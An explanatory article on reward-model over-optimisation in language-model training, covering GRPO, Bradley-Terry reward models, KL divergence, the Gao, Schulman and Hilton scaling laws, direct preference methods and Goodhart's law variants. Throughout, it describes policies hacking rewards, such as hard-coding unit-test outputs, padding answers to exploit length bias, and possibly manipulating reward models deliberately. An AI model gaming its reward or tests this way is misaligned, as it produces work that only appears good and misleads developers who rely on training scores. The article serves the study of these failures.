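# Reward-model over-optimisation, and why dense learned rewards are exploited more readily than fixed verifiable ones

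## Policies, rewards and proxies

Reward-model over-optimisation occurs when further training raises a language model's score but makes the model worse. Developers cannot directly measure most of what they want from a model, so they train it on a score that stands in for what they want. A higher score goes with a better model only up to a point. Over-optimisation is an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. For chatbots, the score usually comes from a second neural network that predicts which answers people will prefer. For mathematics and programming, developers increasingly use a short program that scores an answer by checking it, and several regard the program as the safer target.

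### The policy and how training moves it

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a response gives the probability of the whole response. For a given prompt, the model therefore defines a probability distribution over all the responses it could write. In reinforcement learning, this distribution is called the policy.

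Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the training loop. The policy generates responses to a batch of prompts, a scoring function gives each response a numerical reward, and an optimiser adjusts the model's weights. Each adjustment multiplies the direction in weight space that would make the response more probable by a number for how good the response was. A positive number makes the response more likely, and a negative number makes it less likely. The optimiser works only on responses the policy has already sampled, without showing it a better answer, so a flaw in the reward does no damage until the policy happens to produce a response that benefits from it. Each update then makes such responses more likely, so the next batch contains more of them.

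The raw reward is a poor multiplier because 0.8 may be a high score on one prompt and a low one on another. Most algorithms therefore use the advantage, which measures how much better a response did than some baseline. These algorithms differ mainly in where they get the baseline.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the standard choice in early work on chatbots, trains an additional network, the value function, to predict at each token the reward still to come. PPO computes the advantage from the gap between this prediction and the outcome. It also limits how far one batch can move the policy. For each token, it calculates the ratio of the token's probability under the new weights to its probability under the weights that generated the batch. Once this ratio has moved outside a narrow band around 1 in the intended direction, the token contributes no further gradient.

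The value function is typically about as large as the policy itself, which makes it expensive. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which does without it. The policy writes a group of responses to the same prompt, and GRPO compares each response with the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Every token in the response then receives that same advantage. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) reports a group size of 16 for its reasoning model. Suppose the policy writes 16 answers to a maths problem and 4 are right. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If only one answer is right, its advantage is +3.87. If all 16 are right, or all 16 wrong, every advantage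 is zero and the group has no effect on the weights.

Dividing by the standard deviation gives rewards the same spread however little they originally differed. If a graded score separates sixteen equally good answers by arbitrary hundredths of a point, those differences therefore push the policy about as hard as differences between good and bad answers would. Lambert describes a variant, Dr. GRPO, that omits the division, so small differences in reward have only a small effect on the policy.

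### Two ways to compute a reward

A reward model is a neural network, usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number. Its training data consist of pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a label for the one that a judge preferred. To get from comparisons to scores, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of contests between two items. If the network gives responses A and B the scores s(A) and s(B), the probability that a judge prefers A is

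P(A preferred to B) = σ(s(A) − s(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of one point gives 0.73, and a lead of three points gives 0.95. Training lowers the loss

loss = −ln σ(s(chosen) − s(rejected)),

which is small when the network puts the chosen response well ahead. A pair that the network ranks correctly by one point costs 0.31, and the same pair ranked the wrong way round by one point costs 1.31.

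This loss depends only on differences between scores. As Lambert points out, adding the same constant to every score leaves the loss unchanged, so a score of 4 has no meaning on its own. The loss also constrains scores only for responses like those in the pairs. The network will still score a response unlike any of them, but no comparison has tested whether that score is sensible.

The judge can also be a language model. For the helpfulness reward model in *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI used another of its language models to compare pairs of answers, repeated each comparison four times with the order of the answers randomised, and kept only the 66,000 pairs with a clear margin. It also kept the lengths of chosen and rejected answers comparable across the dataset, because the reward model could otherwise have learned to treat length as a sign of quality.

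A verifiable reward comes from a fixed program. For maths problems with a definite answer, DeepSeek-AI required the model to put its final answer in a set format, such as inside a box, so that a program could compare it with the stored solution. Usually, a match earns an accuracy reward of 1 and anything else earns 0. For code, the program runs the response against test cases written beforehand. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) implements this reward as the fraction of tests passed, so a solution that passes seven tests out of ten earns 0.7. DeepSeek-AI also added an equally weighted format reward for keeping the reasoning inside designated tags. None of these rules checks whether the reasoning is sound, so a correct answer earns the same reward even if the argument behind it is faulty.

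Researchers call training on such checks reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses a reward model instead. The term "verifier" is broader than "verifiable reward" because it covers anything that accepts or rejects a response, and some verifiers are neural networks. For example, the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a reward model that judges whether a free-form answer agrees with a known correct one.

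### Measuring how far the policy has moved

To compare one training run with another, researchers need a measure of how much the optimisation has changed the policy. The usual one is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the reference policy, which is the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. With p for the trained policy and q for the reference policy,

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y) ln( p(y) / q(y) ),

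where the sum runs over all possible responses y. Take a prompt with just two possible responses, to which the reference policy gives a probability of 0.5 each, and suppose that training raises the first to 0.9. The divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or 0.53 − 0.16 = 0.37 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms). Had the first response started at 0.01, reaching the same 0.9 would have taken 3.82 nats. Turning a rare response into a habit is expensive on this measure, while making a common one somewhat commoner is cheap. Real responses are far too numerous to list, so in practice training code estimates the divergence from the probabilities that the two models assign to sampled text. Many developers also subtract a multiple of it from the reward, a KL penalty, to hold the policy near its starting point.

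Best-of-n sampling also optimises against a reward, but without changing any weights. The model draws n responses to a prompt, and a selection step keeps the one with the highest score. The selected responses follow a different distribution from the model's own, and the divergence between the two is ln n − (n − 1)/n, the formula Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Four samples give 0.64 nats and a thousand give 5.9. Their largest run drew 60,000 samples, sixty times as many, but reached only about 10 nats.

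### True reward and proxy reward

A reward model's score and a checking program's result are both proxy rewards. The true reward is the quantity the developers actually want, and normally nobody can compute it. In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) call a proxy misspecified when it fails to rank responses as the true reward would. For example, a unit-test suite is misspecified if a broken program passes it and a sound one fails. Experiments need a stand-in for the true reward. In the synthetic set-up of Gao and colleagues, a large reward model replaces the human judges, and its score is called the gold reward.

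Over-optimisation is the regime in which further gains in proxy reward lower the true reward. Lambert distinguishes it from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An over-optimised policy may earn high proxy reward on new prompts too, but a higher proxy reward no longer means better performance on the true goal.

Reward hacking, the wider term, means behaviour that earns proxy reward without achieving what the reward was meant to measure. A policy that hard-codes the expected outputs of unit tests is hacking the reward the first time it does so, even if the rest of its code is improving and the average true reward is still rising. Over-optimisation concerns the direction of the average true reward, and one can observe it without identifying the behaviour responsible. Usage varies in the literature. Wang and colleagues list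 "reward overoptimization" as a near-synonym of reward hacking, but they also report a stricter definition, from Skalse and colleagues, under which reward hacking requires the expected true reward to fall.

### What "dense" and "fixed" leave open

The phrase "dense learned reward" combines three properties that can vary separately. A reward may be graded, with many possible values, or pass/fail. It may arrive once for the whole response or at every step. A trained network or a hand-written program may compute it. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of reward design, likewise separates whether a reward comes from a trained model from whether it covers the outcome or the steps.

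"Dense" can describe either the grading of a reward or its timing. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) uses it in the first sense, to contrast the single continuous score a reward model gives each response with the 0 or 1 of a checking program. A reward that is dense in timing arrives at many points within a response. The main example is the process reward model, a learned model that scores each step of a solution. An ordinary preference reward model is dense only in grading, since it normally scores a response once, at the end.

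Neither sense of "dense" implies that the reward is learned. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) applies the term both to a process reward model and to an edit distance, a programmed count of the changes needed to turn the output into the target sequence. *DeepSeek-R1* includes another graded, programmed reward, the share of words in the model's reasoning that belong to the intended language. Conversely, the reward models in *SeekJudge* (2026), which judge agents that operate a computer, are learned but give pass/fail verdicts.

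| Reward | Computed by | Values | Given for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference reward model | trained network | graded | whole response |
| Verdict on a computer-use agent (*SeekJudge*) | trained network | pass/fail | whole attempt |
| Process reward model | trained network | graded | each step |
| Match with a stored maths answer | program | pass/fail | whole response |
| Fraction of unit tests passed | program | graded | whole response |
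| Share of words in the intended language (*DeepSeek-R1*) | program | graded | whole response |
| Formal check of every line of a proof | program | pass/fail | each step |

Both learned and verifiable rewards can be held fixed or updated, so "fixed" is no better as a dividing line. Developers commonly leave a reward model unchanged while they train a policy on it, and Gao and colleagues define over-optimisation with reference to "static learned models". A frozen network gives the same response the same score throughout training, as a test suite does. *DeepSeekMath* describes rounds of training in which the reward model is retrained on new samples from the policy, together with 10% of older data, and a developer could also add unit tests halfway through a run. The difference is that a person wrote the rule for a verifiable reward, whereas a reward model's rule comes from fitting a network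 to examples.

DeepSeek-AI did not use neural reward models for reasoning tasks in *DeepSeek-R1* because it had found them susceptible to reward hacking in large-scale training, and the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* calls rule-based checking "resistant to manipulation or exploitation". Wang and colleagues are more doubtful, because a check on the final answer does not examine how the policy reached it. The claim at issue is that, under comparable optimisation, a policy gains more unearned reward from a learned, graded score than from a program that passes or fails an answer. This claim combines two comparisons, learned against programmed and graded against pass/fail, and evidence for one does not necessarily support the other.

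## How true reward rises and then falls under optimisation

Most careful measurements of over-optimisation use learned, graded rewards rather than fixed verifiable ones. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports an early example, using summaries of Reddit posts. Researchers trained several policies against one reward model, with KL penalties of different strengths, so that some stayed near the reference policy and others moved far from it. Human labellers then compared the policies' summaries with human-written ones. Light optimisation improved the summaries. Under heavier optimisation, the labellers' preferences fell below what the reward model predicted, and eventually the two were anti-correlated.

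The researchers saw a similar decline with ROUGE, a programmed score that measures how much wording a summary shares with a reference summary. When they used ROUGE to pick the best of many samples, quality peaked sooner than with the reward model, and at a substantially lower level. So a score that isn't learned can also be over-optimised. This is only weak evidence about pass/fail checks, though, because ROUGE gives a graded score for resemblance, while a maths checker tests whether an answer is right.

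Each point on a curve like this requires new human comparisons, and fitting a formula takes many points. Gao and colleagues avoided collecting that much human data by running their experiments without human raters.

### A gold reward model in place of the labellers

Their gold reward model has 6 billion parameters and comes from InstructGPT, OpenAI's project to make GPT-3 follow instructions. The policy generated pairs of responses to the same prompt, and the researchers labelled the one with the higher gold score as preferred, without adding noise. This produced 100,000 comparisons. They held back a tenth for testing and trained proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised a policy of 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, by best-of-n sampling and separately by PPO, and scored the results with both the proxy and the gold model. The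 gold score influenced the optimisation only through the comparisons.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains why the gold model is generally much larger than the proxies. Human preferences are too complex for a network of limited size to capture fully, and a small proxy trained on a large model's labels similarly can't fully capture the large model's preferences.

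One question in the experiment was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 samples, as ranked by a small proxy, was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a sentence about a tornado full of sharp debris, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. By 30,000 samples, the gold score had recovered to 0.55, for an answer about potholes. Gold scores on single questions are jagged like this, but averaged over many questions they follow a smooth curve that rises and then falls.

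### The two formulas

Gao and colleagues describe that curve in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence from the reference policy. KL divergence behaves like a squared distance for small changes, so its square root is the more natural measure of how far the policy has gone. Their formulas for the average gold reward R are

best-of-n: R = d(a − b d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b ln d)

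The scores are shifted so that R is zero at the reference policy, and the gold scores are also scaled to have a variance of 1. The constants a and b are fitted to the curve and differ between the two methods and between reward models. Roughly, a determines how fast the gold reward rises, and b determines how strongly further optimisation reduces it.

True reward peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is a − 2bd, which is zero at d = a/(2b). For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b ln d − b, which is zero when ln d = a/b − 1. At that point a − b ln d equals b, so the peak reward is b times d.

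| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| d at the peak | a/(2b) | e^(a/b − 1) |
| Gold reward at the peak | a²/(4b) | b × e^(a/b − 1) |
| d at which the whole gain has gone | a/b | e^(a/b) |

With made-up values of a = 0.6 and b = 0.2 under reinforcement learning, the gold reward peaks at 1.48 when d = 7.4 (about 55 nats). It reaches 1.14 by d = 3 (9 nats), is still 1.24 at d = 12 (144 nats), and returns to zero at d = 20 (about 400 nats). The top of the curve is therefore broad, and a developer who stops somewhat too late loses only part of the gain. But the proxy reward normally keeps rising past the peak, so the training score doesn't show where the peak is.

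For best-of-n, take a = 0.6 and b = 0.12. The gain in true reward peaks at 0.75 when d = 2.5 (6.25 nats), which takes about 1,400 samples. The gain falls back to zero at d = 5 (25 nats), which would take about 200 billion samples. With these values, best-of-n can easily pass its peak but could never lower true reward as much as a long reinforcement learning run.

The best evidence for the formulas is that the best-of-n formula extrapolated well beyond the data used to choose it. Gao and colleagues settled on it when they had data only up to 1,000 samples, or about 6 nats, and it still fit well when they ran the experiment up to 60,000 samples, or about 10 nats. For reinforcement learning, they fitted the formula to the early part of each curve and checked it against the rest. This is a weaker test because they had chosen the formula's form by experimenting with those same curves.

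The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it cannot be right very close to the reference policy. Replacing ln d with ln(1 + d) makes the slope finite, but the resulting formula extrapolated substantially worse. Power laws needed a third constant, and the best-fitting ones were close to the logarithm anyway. The researchers found no satisfactory formula for the proxy reward. I would treat the formulas as good summaries of the data over the range measured, because they were not derived from an explanation of why the reward falls.

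The best-of-n results calculate the divergence as ln n − (n − 1)/n, but Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that this expression is only an upper bound. If a model has just two possible responses, equally likely, selecting the better one can at most raise its probability from 0.5 to 1. The divergence therefore cannot exceed 0.69 nats, yet the expression grows without limit as n increases. The expression is accurate when each response is so improbable that the n samples are unlikely to include repeats. Long responses usually meet this condition. For 60,000 samples, though, the most likely response would need a probability well below one in 3.6 billion, and an answer as short as "A sponge" may be too probable. On prompts with short answers, the divergence in the largest run was probably less than 10 nats.

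### What moves the peak

Larger proxies gave higher peaks. With best-of-n, both constants changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. With reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could use the same value of a for every size, and only b fell as the proxy grew. In the example above, cutting b by just a quarter, from 0.2 to 0.15, moves the peak from d = 7.4 to d = 20 and doubles its height, from 1.48 to 3.01. Because the constants change smoothly, the researchers could also predict the peak for a proxy of a given size.

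More preference data also helped, but only above a threshold. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance, which corresponds to an average loss of ln 2, or 0.693. Training on 2,000 comparisons reduced the loss only to 0.686, whereas training on 8,000 reduced it to 0.655. Four passes over the same 2,000 comparisons gave a loss of 0.684 and left the gold score after optimisation unchanged, so the proxies needed new comparisons. Beyond the threshold, extra data raised the gold reward and reduced over-optimisation. However, the constants a and b followed no clean trend with the amount of data, so the results did not establish how much optimisation a given dataset could support.

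The researchers also found weak evidence that two proxies with the same loss on held-out comparisons are equally robust to optimisation, whatever mix of size and data produced that loss. If that held generally, developers could estimate a reward model's robustness before training anything on it.

Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters and found that size had little effect on over-optimisation, although a more capable policy could plausibly find a proxy's flaws faster. The larger policy started from a higher gold reward and gained less from optimisation, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same. Two sizes are not enough to establish a trend, and both models are very small by 2026 standards.

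### Why KL divergence cannot compare the two methods

OpenAI's April 2022 blog post *Measuring Goodhart's law* reports that, in settings such as summarisation, reinforcement learning could typically reach a KL divergence of about 10 nats from the initial policy before the true reward began to fall. Best-of-n would need about 60,000 samples to reach the same divergence, and even then the two methods would not have optimised equally hard.

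Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n to produce the same gain or the same harm. Best-of-n searches close to the reference policy, so its divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. In reinforcement learning, each step starts where the previous one ended, and without a KL penalty the divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps.

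Some of that movement doesn't affect reward. A policy might drift from one phrasing to an equally good one, which increases the divergence without changing the proxy or gold reward. A small, well-aimed change can also alter the policy's behaviour a great deal while adding very few nats of divergence. In a reply to a reader of their post about the work, Gao and colleagues said they had used KL divergence mostly because earlier researchers had.

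When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead of KL divergence, best-of-n and reinforcement learning looked much more alike. Reinforcement learning at first needed a larger rise in proxy reward to reach the same gold reward as best-of-n, but later reached a higher peak gold reward. KL divergence is still useful for comparing runs of the same method, where it gives regular curves. However, a developer can learn little about reinforcement learning from the number of nats that is safe for best-of-n. Gao and colleagues ran their reinforcement learning experiments without a KL penalty, except for a separate set that a later section covers.

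### The same curve in other kinds of training

The pattern has persisted since GPT-3. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports it for rewards based on rubrics, which are written lists of criteria for a good response. In a run trained on medical questions and tested on a different set of medical prompts, proxy and gold scores rose together until about step 240, when the gold score peaked at 31.2%. The proxy kept rising to 72%, and the gap between the two widened from 29 to 44 points. By step 600 the policy was worse than at step 240. In a matching run on science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak.

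A more surprising case is training with no separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, studied methods that train the policy directly on preference pairs. The best known is direct preference optimisation (DPO). It starts from the fact that, if a developer maximises a reward minus β times the KL divergence, the best possible policy p is related to the reference policy q by

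reward = β ln(p/q) + a constant for each prompt.

DPO substitutes the right-hand side for the reward model's score in the Bradley-Terry loss, where the constant cancels. This gives a loss on the policy's probabilities, so training needs neither a reward model nor new samples from the policy. A smaller β lets the policy move further from the reference policy.

The researchers trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on about 92,000 pairs of Reddit summaries, using DPO and two related methods, identity preference optimisation (IPO) and sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC). They tried seven values of β for each. In place of a gold reward, they used a win rate, the share of cases in which GPT-4 preferred the policy's summary to the one in the dataset. For all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. Runs with loose constraints often did best after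 only a quarter of a pass through the data, then got worse.

Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well, so the data confirm that win rates rise and then fall without showing which formula describes this better.

The 1-billion-parameter model moved furthest from its reference policy and over-optimised almost at once, while the largest model, trained with IPO, barely over-optimised. In direct methods, one network acts as both the policy and, through its probabilities, the reward model. This probably explains why size mattered here, despite the finding that policy size made little difference. If so, the result fits the finding that larger reward models are harder to over-optimise.

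Rafailov and colleagues attribute the fall in win rate to how little the preference pairs constrain the policy, even though it is never rewarded for anything outside the dataset. Imagine a prompt with three possible responses, and a dataset in which one labeller preferred the first to the second and another preferred the second to the first. DPO's loss is lowest whenever the policy changes the probabilities of those two responses by the same factor relative to the reference policy. If the reference policy gives the two equal probability, a probability of 0.5 for each satisfies this, but so does a probability of zero for each and 1 for the third response, which nobody has judged. Real datasets cover a tiny fraction of possible responses and leave similar freedom. In a small simulated task with only one preference pair, all three methods moved substantial probability onto sequences absent from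 the data.

The training loss does not show this. With DPO and SLiC, the policy's win rate had little or no relation to how accurately its implicit reward ranked preference pairs.

### How much optimisation the data can support

If sparse comparisons are part of the trouble, a developer would like to know how far a dataset of a given size allows the policy to move. Let M be the number of comparisons and K the KL budget, the largest divergence from the reference policy that the developer permits. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) claim in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* that the achievable gain in true reward grows as the square root of whichever is smaller, ln M or K.

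The claim comes from a simplified model. There is a large stock of possible responses, and each has a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A given response is a candidate answer to a given prompt with probability p. The developer sees M comparisons between responses, and the reference policy chooses among candidates without any information about their rewards. Under these assumptions, no policy can gain more than

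σ √( 2 × min{ K, ln(1 + 2pM) } ).

The proof bounds the gain in two ways, one of which depends on the divergence budget K. To earn more than average, a policy must shift probability towards responses in the upper tail of the normal distribution, and the tail thins so quickly that each further gain requires more divergence than the last. For any positive t, the gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2. This bound is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K), so quadrupling the budget only doubles the most a policy can gain.

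The other bound concerns the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. The developer knows nothing about the rest, so their expected reward is the average. About 2pM of the responses in the data will be candidates for a typical prompt, and even a developer who knew their rewards exactly could do no better than pick the best one. The expected maximum of m draws from a normal distribution is at most σ√(2 ln m) above the mean, which is why the bound contains the logarithm of M.

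Suppose p = 0.01 and M = 300,000. Then ln(1 + 2pM) is 8.7, so the ceiling is 4.17σ and a budget above 8.7 nats cannot raise it. Ten times as much data raises the useful budget by 2.3 nats and the ceiling to 4.69σ, a gain of about 12%. The paper's practical rule is that the budget K should grow only as fast as ln M, because slower growth wastes data and faster growth risks over-optimisation.

Aouad and colleagues also show that a policy can come close to the bound. A developer can use the M comparisons to compare every pair in a set of about √(2M) responses, which gives a complete ranking of the set. When M and K are large, a policy that uses this ranking comes within a factor of √2 of the bound, and noisy labels do not change this in the limit.

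The theorem puts a ceiling on the true reward but does not imply that it falls. In the construction behind the near-attainability result, the proxy score of each response is its expected true reward given the data. A policy that maximises such a proxy never loses true reward as its budget grows; it just stops gaining. A shortage of data can therefore explain why the curve flattens, but the decline requires a proxy whose high scores are systematically too high.

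The experiments follow the design of Gao and colleagues but use newer and larger models. The gold reward model has 70 billion parameters, and the proxies have 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. The researchers took 1,000 prompts from an online chatbot comparison site, sampled 600 responses to each, and paired these to make 300,000 comparisons. They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 of the comparisons. They then ran best-of-n on 128 new prompts, with up to 8,192 samples per prompt, and recorded the highest gold reward each proxy achieved.

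For the smallest proxy, √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. This is strong evidence that the peak does not grow rapidly with data. The evidence for √(ln M) over ln M is much weaker, because ln M explained 99.0%. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, ln M rises only from 6.4 to 12.6, and over that range √(ln M) is nearly a linear function of ln M. With noisy labels, ln M fitted the smallest proxy slightly better. √(ln M) fitted the two larger proxies better by a statistically significant margin when the labels had no noise.

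The rule has further limitations. The researchers fitted the height of the peak, whereas the rule predicts its location. They did not train a policy by reinforcement learning, but imitated the ideal result of such training by reweighting samples from the reference policy. This involves none of the reward-irrelevant drift seen in real training, which can use up the budget without the run coming near the ceiling. Because p is unknown in practice, the rule can guide how a budget grows with the data but cannot set its absolute size. The gold scores were also not normally distributed on the four prompts that the researchers examined, although the predicted pattern still appeared.

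### What a synthetic gold reward cannot show

A gold model makes the true reward measurable by defining it as the output of a network. Over-optimisation in these experiments therefore means that the proxy's scores diverge from the gold model's. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that this omits a second gap, between the labels and what people want. Human labellers sometimes choose a response that only appears to do what they asked, and a policy can learn to produce such responses, which an experiment that treats the labels as the truth will count as successes.

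In the riddle about holes and water, for example, the gold model scored the usual answer, "A sponge", at 0.48 and the sentence about potholes at 0.55, so the pothole answer was better by the experiment's own standard.

The gold model and the proxies may also make the same mistakes, since in the 2022 experiments they had the same architecture and came from the same series of pretrained models. If both overrate long answers, for example, a policy that pads its answers gains both gold and proxy reward, so comparing the two does not reveal the error. This suggests that synthetic experiments show true reward peaking too late and falling too gently, though nobody has measured by how much. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* found the same rise and fall using human labels, which confirms that it is not an artefact of the synthetic method. That result does not test the formulas, and Aouad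 and colleagues leave a test with human preferences to future work.

Gao and colleagues also warned that their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and that the scaling laws might break down for models that could. That alone makes it risky to extrapolate from a 1.2-billion-parameter policy to current systems.

A gold reward is an average, so it can improve while one aspect of behaviour gets worse. *CriticHack* (2026) describes this in robot policies trained on a learned visual reward. The simulator's records, which do not depend on the learned reward, showed the task success rate rising while one kind of failure became more common. Checking only for a drop in overall success would have missed this.

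## Why selecting for a high proxy score selects for its errors

A shortage of preference data can stop true reward from rising, but something more has to happen before it falls. The simplest model of a flawed reward explains only the shortfall. It treats the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error unrelated to quality:

proxy = X + Z,

where X is the true reward of a response and Z is the error, independent of X. A reward model makes the same error every time it scores a given response, so Z is noise only in the sense that the quality of the response doesn't help to predict it.

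### What pure noise does

A response can score highly because it is good or because the error happens to favour it, and the highest scores usually need both. Picking high scores therefore also picks large errors. If X and Z both follow normal distributions, the expected true reward of a response with proxy score s is

E[X | proxy = s] = E[X] + (s − E[X] − E[Z]) × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

The first bracketed term on the right is the proxy gain, the amount by which the score exceeds the average score. The expected true gain is the proxy gain multiplied by the share of the score's variance that comes from true reward. Gao and colleagues prove the formula and show that it also holds approximately for non-normal errors that stay within a narrow range.

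If the true reward and the error have equal variances, a proxy gain of 2 includes a true gain of 1, and the rest is error. If the error has three times the variance of the true reward, the same proxy gain includes a true gain of only 0.5. Suppose both variances are 1 and we pick the best of 100 responses by proxy score. The expected proxy gain is about 3.5 and the expected true gain is about 1.8, whereas choosing by true reward would have gained 2.5.

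Manheim and Garrabrant call this effect regressional Goodhart in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), and consider it unavoidable for any inexact measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019) still describes it as the easiest form to beat, because Bayes' rule gives the correction. In the normal model, the correction multiplies every proxy gain by the same fraction. This removes the bias from the developer's forecast but leaves the ranking unchanged, so best-of-n still selects the same response.

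Correcting scores for their expected error changes which response ranks highest only if some scores are noisier than others. Suppose true rewards have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. A response with a score of 3 and an error variance of 3 has an expected true reward of 0.75. One with a score of 2 and an error variance of 1 has an expected true reward of 1, so it is the better choice despite its lower score.

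Under the formula, a higher proxy reward always means a higher true reward on average, because the multiplier is positive however large the noise. Optimising further would therefore never do harm, though true reward would rise by less than proxy reward. Since gold reward did fall in their experiments, Gao and colleagues concluded that either the errors broke the formula's assumptions or another mechanism was at work. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the tail of the error distribution determines whether over-optimisation is merely useless or harmful, as the next section discusses.

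### How true reward comes to fall

In his original 1975 remark about British monetary policy, Charles Goodhart said that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. Manheim and Garrabrant list extremal, causal and adversarial mechanisms in addition to the regressional one.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation reaches cases where the usual relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. The proxy may work in ordinary cases but omit terms that matter in extreme ones. Or the relationship may change, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds above its design limit. Wang and colleagues point out that strong optimisation pushes a language model towards responses that were rare in the reward model's training data.

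A small change to the noise model can make true reward fall as the proxy score rises. Suppose the reward model scores 90% of responses without error because they resemble its training data, and scores the other 10%, which are unfamiliar, with an error variance of 3. True rewards have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 in both groups. Among responses with a proxy score of 2, 20% are unfamiliar and the average true reward is 1.70. Among those with a score of 4, 96% are unfamiliar and the average true reward is 1.13. The unfamiliar responses are no worse than the others on average, but they supply nearly all the extreme scores. True reward would slowly climb again here at even higher scores. For a lasting decline, the unfamiliar responses would have to get worse as their scores rise.

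Response length can produce such a decline. Gao and colleagues imagine a set of comparisons in which the longer answer is always better. A reward model trained on them would learn to reward length, and would keep doing so for answers longer than any in the data, even when extra words no longer help. In other experiments in the same InstructGPT setting, they saw optimised policies write very long answers to questions that called for short ones.

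Causal Goodhart can occur even if length itself never improved an answer. Informative answers tend to be long, so a reward model can learn to use length as a sign of quality. If the policy then adds words without adding information, the score rises, while true reward stays level if readers don't mind the padding and falls if they do. Wang and colleagues argue that policies favour such features because they are easier to produce than better reasoning.

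Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish selecting among existing cases from intervening to change them, and only intervention produces causal Goodhart. Best-of-n selects from what the reference policy already generates, so the long answers it picks may still be more informative than average. Reinforcement learning is closer to an intervention because it changes the policy itself and can train it to pad answers to every prompt.

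### Evidence on response length

According to *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), policies often increase their reward by writing longer responses, which exploits human raters' preference for detail. In that case, the reward model may be predicting its labels correctly, and the error is in the labels. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) instead attributes length bias to a spurious correlation in the reward model's training data. The researchers added a penalty during reward-model training to weaken such correlations, and with stronger penalties, the reward model ranked shorter responses higher.

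The bias can also go in the opposite direction. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school maths problems. For each problem, they compared an incorrect answer with a correct one of similar length (averaging about 184 and 171 words), and then with a padded version of the correct answer (averaging 477 words). Padding should not change how often a reward model ranks the correct answer higher, but it had a statistically significant effect in all five.

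An older reward model did no better than chance when the answers were of similar length, but usually ranked the correct answer higher when that answer was padded, so it was evidently responding to length rather than correctness. Several newer models had the opposite bias and sometimes ranked a concise wrong answer above a verbose right one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, and seem to have overcorrected. A policy trained against one of these models might become too terse, but Fein and colleagues measured the reward models' rankings and did not train any policies.

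### The adversarial case and the fitted constants

Adversarial Goodhart involves a second agent with its own goals. Manheim and Garrabrant illustrate it with a possibly apocryphal story from colonial India, in which the British authorities paid a bounty for dead cobras and people began breeding cobras to collect it. In one of their variants, the agent isn't hostile, but an incentive leads it to optimise a flawed measure harder. Ordinary reinforcement learning arguably fits that description. Gao and colleagues use the term only for deliberate manipulation, which they thought their models were too weak to attempt.

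They also use the four categories to interpret the constants in their fitted formulas for gold reward, which are d(a − b d) for best-of-n and d(a − b ln d) for reinforcement learning, where d is the square root of the KL divergence. The proxy score rises roughly in proportion to d, and they interpret the gap between the slope of that line and a as regressional Goodhart. If the proxy score rose by 1 per unit of d and a were 0.6, error would account for 40% of the proxy gain before any decline set in. They attribute b mostly to extremal Goodhart, which fits their finding that b was smaller for larger reward models, since these presumably cope better with unfamiliar responses. They expected causal Goodhart to look much like regressional Goodhart in their data.

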